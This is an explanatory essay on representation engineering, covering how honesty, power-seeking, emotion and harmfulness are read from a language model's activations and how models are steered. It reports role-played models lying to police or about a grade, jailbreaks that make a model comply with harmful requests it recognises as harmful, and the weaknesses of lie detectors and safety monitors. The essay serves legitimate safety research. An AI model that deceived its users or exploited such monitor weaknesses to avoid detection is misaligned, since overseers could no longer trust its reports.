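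They also describe a case in which the choice of method changed the answer. Researchers trained an artificial network to make context-dependent decisions, so that some of its input was irrelevant on each trial. One method searched for directions that correlated with each variable, and another fitted a latent circuit. The methods gave contradictory accounts of how the network represented the irrelevant information, and interventions on the network supported only the latent-circuit account. A direction that tracks a variable well may therefore give the wrong idea of how the network uses it.

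Claims that neural manifolds are low-dimensional also need more care than they usually get. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* found manifolds of about two or three dimensions in networks trained on standard laboratory tasks, and attributed this to the tasks' simplicity, since the networks had to encode little more than one angle. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, adds that analysing a manifold requires studying its shape as well as reducing the number of dimensions. A language model presumably has to keep track of far more than an angle to write a paragraph, so findings from the laboratory tasks give little reason to expect its internal space to be simple.

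The dispute was still open when Zou and colleagues were preparing their paper. In August 2023, about six weeks before it appeared, Barack, Krakauer and Engel spoke at a conference workshop on whether the two views could be combined. The workshop abstract, CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), lists several things the Hopfieldian approach had yet to incorporate, including the different types of brain cell and the mechanisms that create representational spaces. Work on combining the two views continues, for example in the lecture notes *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure* by Manoogian, Pal and colleagues (2026). Neuroscientists still disagree about whether manifolds reveal the brain's underlying dynamics or merely summarise correlated data, a question *Model Predictive Control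 on the Neural Manifold* calls "contentious". Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view had shown more promise for higher-level cognition, but they didn't mention these disagreements.

### Is mechanistic interpretability Sherringtonian?

Zou and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability and the Sherringtonian view both treat individual neurons and their connections as the main units of analysis. This description fits some early work on image classifiers, in which researchers identified curve-detecting neurons and traced the connections between them. It fits later work on language models less well because of superposition.

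Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied superposition in 2022 with networks small enough to draw. In one experiment, a network had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five. Write the features as a list *x*. The network computed

*h = W x*

and then

*x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)*

where *h* is the pair of numbers, *W* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When many features were present at once, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

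The pentagon works because rare features seldom interfere with one another. If each arrow has length 1, its dot product with itself is 1, with each of its two neighbours about 0.31, and with each of the other two arrows about −0.81. When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the negative values and a small negative adjustment removes the 0.31s, leaving only the correct feature. The network makes errors when several features appear together, but if this happens rarely, storing five features is worth the occasional error.

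In a network like this, neither of the two middle units represents a single feature, because almost every feature affects both, so the components of a circuit would have to be the five directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting practice in language models, where researchers approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus an error. Circuit researchers who work this way treat a representation as a pattern spread over many neurons, just as Zou and colleagues do. Even the 2023 paper, in its review of earlier work, defines circuits as connections between "individual neurons or features".

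A circuit researcher still asks a Sherringtonian question, which is how one feature causes another. But a circuit of features resembles the latent circuits that Langdon and colleagues propose for the cortex, where each node is a direction in activity space and each connection lets one direction drive another. It also avoids part of Barack and Krakauer's objection to Sherringtonian explanations, because the nodes that carry content need not be single cells. Anyone who represents "snow" and "white" as directions still faces the problem of combining them, whether or not they study circuits.

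Superposition did not settle which patterns should count as features. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, wrote that research on superposition had not yet shown how to group neurons, so they experimented on whole layers instead. But researchers looking for representations also face the problem of finding the right units.

Brains and language models also differ in ways that make attractors harder to carry over than trajectories. An attractor requires a system to apply the same rule repeatedly until it settles. A language model runs through its layers only once per token, and each layer has its own weights, so its activations don't need to settle. But one can still treat the activations at successive layers as a trajectory, or follow the model from one token to the next. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) later did something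 similar for step-by-step reasoning.

Some of the appeal of population methods in neuroscience also comes from the difficulty of measuring brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) links the popularity of the Hopfieldian view to new devices that record many neurons at once, and notes that studying the geometry of representations can be fruitful even with indirect measurements of neural activity. A neuroscientist who records a few hundred neurons out of many millions, without knowing their connections, has good reason to value results that do not depend on which neurons the device reached. Researchers who have a language model's weights do not face this problem, so they have to justify population methods by what those methods explain.

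### What happens when researchers remove layers?

Zou and colleagues give an argument for the Hopfieldian view that does not depend on the analogy with brains. Networks can keep working after whole layers are removed, which they call "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition". If a circuit is a chain of components that are each necessary, removing one should break the circuit.

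The evidence starts with image classifiers called residual networks. In an ordinary network, each layer replaces its input with something new. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input:

*y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)*

Here *y₀* is the input and *f₁* is the computation in the first block. Language models have the same design. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks to sort small images into ten categories, then deleted blocks without retraining. Removing almost any single block made no noticeable difference. Removing a block that also reduced the size of the image had only a modest effect. In an ordinary network of 15 layers, removing any one layer reduced performance to the level of guessing.

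The team then deleted several blocks at once and, in another experiment, changed the order of blocks. Errors increased smoothly as the team deleted or reordered more blocks. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly.

Veit and colleagues explained the result by writing out the sum. After two blocks, the output is

*y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))*

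so information can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both. That makes four paths, and each further block doubles the number. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. An ordinary network has a single path, and any deletion cuts it. More than 95% of the paths through the residual network use between 19 and 35 of its blocks, and the signals that adjust the weights in training come mostly from relatively short paths.

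This is good evidence that residual networks aren't a single chain of necessary steps. But the explanation for the network's robustness is based on its connections, which give information different routes through it, and doesn't involve representations. Overall accuracy on ten categories is also a coarse measure. A network could lose its ability to recognise an unusual kind of bird without visibly changing that figure, and circuit researchers usually study skills about that narrow.

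### Self-repair in a language model

McGrath and colleagues studied one narrow skill, factual recall, in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The team measured how much each part contributed to the score of the model's top-ranked next token.

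The researchers measured each part's effect on the score in two ways. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to the score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the part's output is replaced with outputs recorded on 15 other prompts and the consequences spread through the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a part should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

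This happened because later layers made up for the damage. In one example, when the team knocked out the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some of the late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and when that score fell, they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a part that had added 10 points to the score would lower it by only about 3.

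Nobody trained the model to survive such damage, and the cause of self-repair is unknown. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as the general explanation because their model was trained without it.

Their results do complicate circuit research. Researchers often find circuits by knocking out components one by one and keeping those that matter, but self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. If layer 18 normally supplies an answer but layer 20 can supply it instead, it is also unclear whether an explanation of the answer should include layer 20.

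However, McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair itself as a simple circuit. Let *u* be the information in the prompt and let *x* be a component that normally passes it on, so that *x = u*. The output is

*y = x + f(x, u)*

where *f* is a backup. If *f* equals 0 when *x = u* and equals *u* when an experimenter has set *x* to zero, then the output is *u* in both cases. Researchers had seen the same pattern before. The team that worked out how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John found that when they disabled the components that copy the name, others took over, and they included these backups in their circuit.

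A circuit account therefore fails only if it assumes that every component is indispensable. An airliner can keep flying after losing one hydraulic system, and engineers explain this with a diagram that shows the others. Self-repair makes a network's circuit diagram larger and harder to draw, which supports the practical complaint that circuit analysis takes too much work, but not the claim that circuits couldn't explain the behaviour even in principle.

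### Are circuits and representations rival explanations?

A Hopfieldian could still cite self-repair as partial support. Whichever layer supplies the word "baseball", the model has represented the right sport by the time it answers. A description of what the model represents would therefore hold for both the intact model and the damaged one, while a list of active components would have to change. The support is only partial because McGrath and colleagues measured contributions to the final score and left open whether the backup layer also restores the features that the missing layer would have passed to later layers. If it doesn't, the model gives the same answer from a different internal state.

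More recent work suggests that layers interact closely even when nobody damages the model. Patrawala and colleagues used about 100,000 tokens of text to measure the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In five of the seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. For two random lists of 4,096 numbers, the similarity would rarely be more than 0.03 from zero. The contributions of layers further apart were not opposed on average.

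The reversal appeared only later in training. It was a response to the preceding layer, since it grew when the researchers increased that layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect, so it isn't essential to how language models work.

Where it does occur, it complicates a purely representational account. Someone who reads a direction at one layer may have found a feature that the next layer removes. By Barack and Krakauer's standard, a representation has to be something the system uses, and finding out whether the model uses this feature requires examining what the following layers do with it. Zou and colleagues cited earlier studies in which residual networks gradually refine their representations from layer to layer as support for the Hopfieldian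 view. If refinement includes undoing the previous layer's work, describing it properly requires an account of how the layers are connected.

The dispute between circuits and representations is mainly about which should come first in an explanation. If someone asks why a model called a false statement true, "it represented the statement as true" may be a better first answer than a list of 200 connections, and the connections may then explain why it had that representation. Barack and Krakauer's ranking suits this kind of question. It suits questions about intervention less well, because two systems can have the same geometry and respond differently to the same disturbance. Steering a model is one such disturbance. To predict what else will change when they add a direction at one layer, representation engineers need to know what the later layers do with it.

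## How are honesty, power-seeking and emotion read from a model's activations?

Zou and colleagues read concepts from a language model with a procedure they call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which they compare to brain imaging. A neuroscientist might show volunteers pictures of faces and of houses and compare their brain activity in the two cases. With LAT, researchers write prompts that bring out a concept, record the model's activations, and find the direction along which those activations differ most, called the reading vector. Each layer has its own reading vector, and researchers score new text by taking the dot product of its activations with that vector.

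### Prompts for concepts and functions

To read a concept from a model's activations, researchers prompt the model to consider that concept in a text. One concept in the 2023 paper is utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. The prompt tells the model to consider the happiness in a scenario, gives the scenario, and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". The model must then predict a word for the amount of happiness, so its activations at that point should contain an estimate of it. Accuracy fell sharply when the team gave the model only the scenarios.

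To read a function such as lying, researchers give a chat model two contrasting roles, because asking it a question about a text is not enough. For honesty, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest". Both prompts are followed by the same statement, presented as if the model had written it. For power-seeking, the roles are an ambitious person who seeks power and a docile one who avoids it.

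### Which token to record

For concepts, Zou and colleagues usually record activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole scenario and is about to answer. Activations at the token that names the concept, such as "happiness", also worked well in the middle layers. For functions, they record activations at every token of the response, because the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout it, so a 20-token statement gives 20 pairs of activations.

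The choice of token affects how much a misleading prompt lowers accuracy. In one experiment, the team added a hint in which the user guessed wrongly at the answer and then asked what the model thought. On utility, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% when they read the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% when they read "happiness". On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token and from 52.4% to 51.8% at a token in the middle of "truthfulness". The last token is possibly more affected because the model prepares its reply there, so the activations reflect what the user seems to want as well as what is true.

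### From pairs of activations to a direction

The next step is to subtract one activation from the other in each pair. Typically 5 to 128 pairs are enough. Zou and colleagues normalise the differences so that a few large ones don't dominate, then apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA first centres the points by subtracting their average from each one. It then finds the first principal component, which is the direction along which the points are most spread out around that average.

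Centring causes a problem if every difference runs the same way, from dishonest to honest. Suppose a layer has two units, the first of which responds to honesty and the second to the topic of the statement. Four pairs give the differences

(2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, −1)

All four agree that honesty raises the first unit by 2. Their average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves

(0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −1)

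The honesty signal has disappeared. Only the second unit still varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the topic direction.

Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The four points become

(−2, −1), (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1)

Their average is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The average squared value is 4 in the first unit and 1 in the second, and the two units do not vary together. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0), which is also the direction of the average difference, (2, 0).

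This agreement is no accident. Write each difference as

*dᵢ = m + eᵢ*

where *m* is the average difference and *eᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to pair *i*. With alternating signs, the points average roughly zero. Their spread along a direction *v* of length 1 is then the average of (*v · dᵢ*)², since squaring removes the signs. Because the *eᵢ* average zero, this equals

*(v · m)² + average of (v · eᵢ)²*

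The first term is largest when *v* points along *m*, where it equals |*m*|², the squared length of the average difference. The second term is the noise. If the noise is no greater than *L* in any direction, then the angle *θ* between the first principal component and *m* satisfies

*sin² θ ≤ L / |m|²*

For instance, if *L* is 1% of |*m*|², the two directions are at most about 6 degrees apart. LAT gives nearly the same direction as averaging the differences when the concept outweighs the noise, but the two directions can be completely different when it doesn't. If the four differences had been (2, 3), (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, −3), the spread would be 4 in the first unit and 9 in the second. PCA would then return the topic direction even with alternating signs, while the average would still be (2, 0).

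Averaging requires researchers to know which member of each pair has more of the concept. For honesty they always know, because they wrote the instructions, so PCA has no obvious advantage. For concepts such as utility, Zou and colleagues often pair scenarios at random and use no labels. The happier scenario comes first in some pairs and second in others, so the differences already point in both directions and researchers don't need to alternate their signs. A plain average of these differences would be close to zero, but PCA can still find the direction. *SteeringSafety*, a 2025 benchmark, distinguishes the two methods on this basis, defining LAT by differences between randomly paired activations and listing the difference of means separately.

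Later descriptions sometimes leave out the alternating signs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the 2023 method as PCA on the plain differences, and point out that identical differences have no spread, so the first component is undefined. This objection is valid for their formula but not for the 2023 paper's. In their data on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the PCA direction was nearly at right angles to the difference between positive and negative examples. Centring the differences without alternating their signs would produce this result, but strong noise could too.

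The same problem has appeared in working software. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad used a steering library to compare one fixed prompt about oceans with prompts about a range of other words. The library applied PCA to unsigned differences. Because the oceans prompt was the same in every pair, centring removed it, and the result was exactly the first principal component of the other prompts. PCA directions from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 when the direction was the average difference. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, offers one remedy, a version of PCA that centres each pair on its own midpoint. Each difference then enters once with each sign, at half its length, so the average is exactly zero.

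PCA also doesn't determine which end of the direction is which, because the data have the same spread along *v* and −*v*. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign, and often the layer too. They describe the method as unsupervised because it computes the direction without labels. But in a model with 40 layers, using labels to choose both the layer and the sign means selecting from 80 candidates.

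### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes. A model that repeats a myth it has learned is honest but not truthful, while a model that represents the right answer but gives a wrong one is dishonest. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of the model's beliefs that does not depend on its answer, and Zou and colleagues proposed LAT for this purpose.

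"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" first tried its reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), on five standard question-answering tests. For each test, LAT used a handful of example questions to find a direction for correctness in the model's activations, then chose the answer that scored highest along it. For comparison, the same Llama 2 models answered normally after seeing the same number of solved examples. Averaged over three sizes of model, LAT was more accurate on every test, by 0.8 percentage points on common-sense questions and up to 10.8 on science questions from OpenbookQA. The largest model, however, scored 78.5% on the common-sense test when answering normally and 75.1% with LAT.

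Zou and colleagues got more striking results on a version of TruthfulQA in which the model must pick the single correct answer from several options. The standard scoring method chooses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. They also asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. For LAT, they used three sources of examples: 50 from a science test, 5 generated by a Llama model, and 6 questions that come with TruthfulQA, each paired with a true and a false answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right.

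| Llama 2 chat model | Most likely answer | Model's own ratings | LAT, with each set of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0, 58.9, 58.2 |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6, 53.1, 54.2 |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9, 69.8, 69.8 |

Three different sets of examples gave similar results, which suggests that the directions capture something more general than the style of one dataset. Zou and colleagues also concluded that larger models have better internal models of truth. The evidence is mixed, because the 13-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one with every set of examples. With the science questions, reading the larger model's activations was slightly less accurate than using the ratings it gave in words.

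The researchers attribute the low scores in the first column largely to dishonesty, meaning that the models knew the right answers and gave others. But the scores can be explained without dishonesty. Choosing the most likely text favours phrases that people often write, including common misconceptions, so a model can assign a high probability to a myth without asserting it in a sense that counts as lying. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model to rate the answers, it got 59.2% right, so asking also revealed much of what LAT found in its activations.

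LAT's accuracy also depended on the choice of layer and examples. Zou and colleagues chose the layers behind the table's figures with small labelled sets, such as 25 science questions. When they instead used whichever layer did best on TruthfulQA, the 13-billion-parameter model's score with the third set of examples rose from 54.2% to 64.2%. They acknowledge that a small fraction of runs can do much worse than average. With so few examples and thousands of activations, the first principal component sometimes picks up a superficial feature that the examples happen to share. PCA failed in the same way in the example with (2, 3) and (2, −3), where it found the topic.

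### The lie detector

To study honesty as a function, the team had the model process true statements from a dataset by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, each in both an honest and a dishonest role. The resulting vector distinguished the two roles in new examples more than 90% of the time.

To turn this into a lie detector, they scored each token at the model's middle 20 layers, where reading worked best, added the scores and reversed the sign:

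*lie score = −(a₁ · v₁ + a₂ · v₂ + … + a₂₀ · v₂₀)*

Here *aₗ* is the token's activation at one of these layers and *vₗ* is that layer's reading vector. A high total means the activations resemble those from the dishonest role.

The researchers then tried the vectors on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model with its safety training removed, in scenarios that didn't instruct it to lie. In one, the model played a student who had copied a friend's homework, and it confessed to the teacher. In another, it played someone who had killed a person and didn't want to get caught, and it told the police it had acted in self-defence. The second answer showed far more activity in the dishonest direction. This is encouraging because the prompts looked nothing like the ones used to produce the vectors. But the scenarios differ in many ways besides honesty, since one is about homework and the other about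 killing.

In a longer example that kept the situation the same, the model played a student who had earned a D−, thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and now had to report the grade. At first it reported the D−. When the user asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. When the model wrote the honest answer, it gave the letter D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign that it could easily have lied.

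The detector also responded to phrases such as "say that I did better", in which the model was discussing a lie without telling one. The researchers reported that it picked up activity associated with lying as well as lies themselves, and that it responded to hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up without evident intent to deceive. They left a full evaluation to later work. The detector's false alarm rate is unknown because it was not tested on a large set of honest answers.

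### Power, morality and risk

For power, Zou and colleagues used a dataset of scenarios ranked by how much power they involve, with labels for ten kinds, including military, economic and political power. The reading vectors generalised better when the researchers used the rankings to pair scenarios that differed greatly in power. Even so, power had the lowest accuracy of the five concepts for which they reported a comparable figure:

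| Concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability | 92.6% |
| Risk | 90.7% |
| Morality | 85.0% |
| Utility | 81.0% |
| Power | 72.5% |

A model has to represent power both to summarise a coup and to plan one, so even an accurate reading of power would not show whether the model is inclined to seek it. To monitor inclinations, Zou and colleagues therefore switched to the paired roles and built two indicators, one for power-seeking and one for immorality. Both responded when Vicuna's output included the option of threatening children with a gun for money. However, the immorality indicator also responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer. Zou and colleagues suggested that the phrase itself might be strongly associated with immoral acts, and acknowledged that the indicator may not reliably track intent. This is a serious weakness in a safety monitor, because such phrases are common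 in police reports, crime novels and history books.

The experiment on risk tested whether separate readings fit together. Risk can be defined as expected loss:

*risk = sum over outcomes of probability × max(0, −utility)*

Risk here counts only bad outcomes, so an action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 10% chance of one worth −20 has a risk of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Zou and colleagues had one model write the five most plausible consequences of each action. They used directions for probability and utility in another model to calculate the risk, and compared the result with a direct reading of risk. After a logarithmic adjustment, the two rose together, most clearly in the earlier layers. This is better evidence that the model has an organised set of concepts than any single accuracy figure, although dangerous-sounding words could push both measures in the same direction.

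The team also used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a vector for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B. They then added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. The vector stayed more than 90% accurate, even though one jailbreak worked about half the time and another nearly always. They concluded that the model still recognised the requests as harmful and complied for some other reason. If so, a developer could try to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. But the harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, so the vector might partly have tracked how they were written, which jailbreaks don't change because they leave the original request in place.

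### Emotion

For emotion, Zou and colleagues chose happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, the six emotions psychologist Paul Ekman identified as basic. They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios addressed to "you" without naming the emotion. A scenario for disgust described finding a worm in your apple, and one for fear described getting lost in an unfamiliar city without a working phone.

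The researchers fed the emotional scenarios to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and plotted its activations at each layer with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The emotions were mixed together in the early layers but separated into six clusters in later ones. Scenarios that combined emotions, such as the happiness and sadness of clearing out a workspace for retirement, formed their own clusters. Since the scenarios did not name the emotions, the model must have inferred something about them from the events, though the scenarios' subject matter may also have helped to separate the clusters.

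The researchers then extracted a vector for each emotion. They reported that these vectors classified scenarios very well, but gave accuracy figures only for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On drawings of a cartoon character, the best of CLIP's 12 layers identified disgust with 60.9% accuracy and happiness with 74.2%.

Zou and colleagues describe the vectors as indicators of the model's own emotional arousal, but decline to say whether it has emotions as people do. They prompted the model to consider the emotion in a scenario, which treats emotion as a property of the text and so supports a more modest description. A reader can recognise that a story is frightening without feeling afraid, and the clusters would look the same in either case. To connect the vectors with the model's behaviour, the researchers had to change its activations and see whether its tone changed.

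### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment for finding out what a direction does:

1. Correlation: check whether scores on the direction predict the concept in new examples, including examples unlike those used to find it.
2. Manipulation: increase or decrease activity along the direction and look for a change in behaviour. This tests whether it has a causal effect.
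3. Termination: remove activity along the direction and measure how much performance drops. This tests whether the direction is necessary.
4. Recovery: remove the concept completely, restore only this direction, and measure how much performance returns. This tests whether the direction is sufficient.

Termination tests, which remove a concept from the model, resemble neuroscientists' studies of brain damage. Recovery tests, which remove a concept and then restore it, resemble geneticists' experiments that disable a gene and put it back. Recovery is hard to test in a language model because removing a concept completely requires knowing everywhere the model represents it. Most of the paper's experiments test correlation and manipulation.

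For utility, the team compared five ways of finding a direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and ran every test except recovery. The first two were PCA and the difference of means. The third subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The fourth used K-means, an algorithm that sorted the unlabelled scenarios into two groups, and took the difference between the groups' centres. The fifth was logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe on labelled examples.

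The manipulation test used 250 scenarios cut off in the middle. The model continued each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and a separate model judged which continuation was more positive. The direction from logistic regression predicted utility best but barely changed what the model wrote. The Love–Hate direction predicted and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA, K-means and the difference of means did well on all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

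The weights that best predict a concept can be poor for steering. Suppose one unit's activation is *c + n*, where *c* is the concept and *n* is noise, and another unit's activation is just *n*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *c* exactly, so the best weights for a classifier are (1, −1). But only the first unit changes when the concept changes, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering with (1, −1) also pushes down the second unit, which has nothing to do with the concept and helps the classifier only by cancelling noise.

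*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a companion post from a 2023 training programme in which Hendrycks was the mentor, reports a similar experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Logistic regression was right about 83% of the time and Love–Hate about 78%. Because the experimenters had turned every direction to point towards higher utility, even random directions reached about 60%, so 50% would be too low a baseline. Logistic regression was again worse at steering, at least in the later layers. Its direction was unlike the others, which closely resembled one another.

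In a stricter test of removal, they removed a direction and then trained a new classifier to see whether it could still recover utility from what remained. Removing the difference of means, or the first principal component of the paired differences, took away most of the information. Removing the Love–Hate or logistic regression direction made no visible difference. K-means and PCA on unpaired activations also did badly, although both had done well in the 2023 paper.

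Removal is demanding because a small error in the direction can leave much of the concept's signal behind. Suppose a direction is 30 degrees away from the one the model uses. Its dot product with the true direction is still cos 30°, or 87% of the maximum, so it works well for reading and steering. But removing it leaves sin 30°, or half, of the signal, which a new classifier can detect. Two directions can therefore look almost equally good in a demonstration but capture very different amounts of the concept.

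### Lying, or the instruction to lie?

To extract the honesty vector, the researchers supplied the same true statement in both the honest and dishonest roles, so the model never lied, even where following its instructions would have meant saying something false. Honesty was supposed to be the only difference that recurred across pairs, but the instruction also differed in every pair. The vector's accuracy of over 90% on new examples therefore shows that it can distinguish between the two instructions, but not that it can detect a lie.

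This design is meant to keep the vector from learning to recognise false sentences, as it might have if the model had lied in one role and told the truth in the other. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a later version that also discards the last five tokens of each response. The probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the statement true or false, which is meant to leave only the model's intention as shaped by the prompt. However, the intention and the instruction still change together, so a probe could do equally well in training by learning either one.

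*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested whether probes trained on pairs of instructions detect lying by inserting responses that were neither true nor false. The probes could still tell the instructions apart. In a game where following a deceptive instruction meant giving a rival false answers, such probes did not consistently give higher scores to lies.

Some evidence also suggests that the direction tracks more than the instruction to lie. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* rebuilt the 2023 detector for another open model, Mistral-7B. When told to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works, the model instead wrote accurately about his influence, and the detector scored the answer as honest. A detector that responded only to the instruction to lie should have scored it as dishonest. But the same detector scored an accurate description of a common misconception as dishonest,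 and it also responded to fiction and to correct computer code. It seems to have tracked some property of the model's writing that is much broader than lying.

Researchers can also hold the prompt fixed and vary the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe that Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained this way on 129,776 responses, in pairs of one truthful and one dishonest reply to the same prompt. The probe therefore couldn't separate the two by the instruction in the prompt alone. But the dishonest replies contradicted information in the prompt, so the probe could have learned to detect contradictions, which also occur when a model makes an honest mistake.

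The most informative cases are those in which a model's behaviour differs from its instructions, such as when it ignores an order to lie or lies without being told to. The false story to the police was of the second kind, but a few such examples cannot establish how reliable a detector is. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained separate probes on instructed and spontaneous deception and tested each on the other kind. It also found that success at detecting deception does not always bring success at controlling it, so changing a direction that reliably identifies lies might not prevent them.

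## How are those directions used to steer a model?

To steer a model, researchers change its activations partway through a run and let the later layers continue from the changed values. Zou and colleagues had to choose a controller, which supplies the change, and an operation, which combines the change with the existing activations. Their best results on honesty came from controllers that did not use reading vectors.

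### Three controllers

The simplest controller is the reading vector. Researchers multiply it by a coefficient that sets the strength and add it to the activations at several layers. This takes very little extra computation when the model runs, because the vector is computed in advance. But it shifts the activations in the same direction and by the same amount for every input.

A contrast vector is the difference between a model's activations when it processes the same text with two opposed instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". It is computed anew for each input. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Zou and colleagues added a quarter of this vector to the activations at every third layer from layer 10 to layer 37.

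The researchers alter the earliest target layer first, compute the contrast vector for the next one with that change in place, and continue upwards. If they computed all ten vectors in advance, the vector for layer 13 would describe a model whose layer 10 was still unaltered. By the time the model reached layer 13, the change at layer 10 would already have moved the activations, and the prepared vector would have less effect. Because of the extra runs, every answer takes more than three times the usual computation.

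The third controller, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), steers the model through training. It trains adapters, which are small sets of weights attached to a frozen model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a single attention matrix has 5,120 × 5,120 weights, or about 26 million. Its adapter consists of two smaller matrices, 5,120 × 8 and 8 × 5,120, whose product is added to the original matrix. Training therefore adjusts only 81,920 weights, about 0.3% of the number in the original matrix.

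Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to produce particular words, whereas LoRRA trains it to produce particular activations. For each training example, the original model processes an instruction three times, with a neutral prompt and with the two opposed ones. The target at each chosen layer is

*t = r + αc + βv*

Here *r* is the original model's activation under the neutral prompt, *c* is the contrast vector, *v* is an optional reading vector, and *α* and *β* set their strengths. If *p* is the adapted model's activation under the neutral prompt, the loss is

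*loss = sum over target layers of ‖p − t‖*

where ‖*p − t*‖ is the distance between the two. Only the tokens of the response count towards it. Training reduces this distance, so the model learns to behave internally as if it had received a strong version of the positive instruction.

Suppose the neutral prompt gives (1, 1), the positive one (1.2, 1) and the negative one (0.8, 1). The contrast vector is then (0.4, 0). With the values used for honesty, *α* = 5 and *β* = 0, the target is (3, 1). An adapted model that reaches (2, 1) still has a loss of 1. The target lies far beyond the (1.2, 1) that the positive prompt produces.

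Training for honesty with LoRRA took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, drawn from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Researchers can then merge the adapters into the model's weights, so the model runs at its normal speed. LoRRA trains the model toward a pattern of activations, which is a top-down target, but does so by changing the model's connections.

### Three operations

The operation determines what happens to activations that already differ from one another. Take two activations, (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1), and the direction *v* = (1, 0):

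| Operation | Formula | (0.5, 1) becomes | (−0.5, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | *a′ = a + v* | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Add according to sign | *a′ = a + sign(a · v) v* | (1.5, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Project out | *a′ = a − ((a · v) / ‖v‖²) v* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose *v* stands for harmfulness, and the first activation comes from a harmful request and the second from a harmless one. Addition moves both by the same amount, so the harmless request now has a positive score too, and the model may refuse it. Adding according to sign raises the positive score and lowers the negative one, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 3. Projection removes the gap, along with any information about harmfulness in this direction. Researchers can instead subtract *v* to suppress a concept while keeping the differences between inputs.

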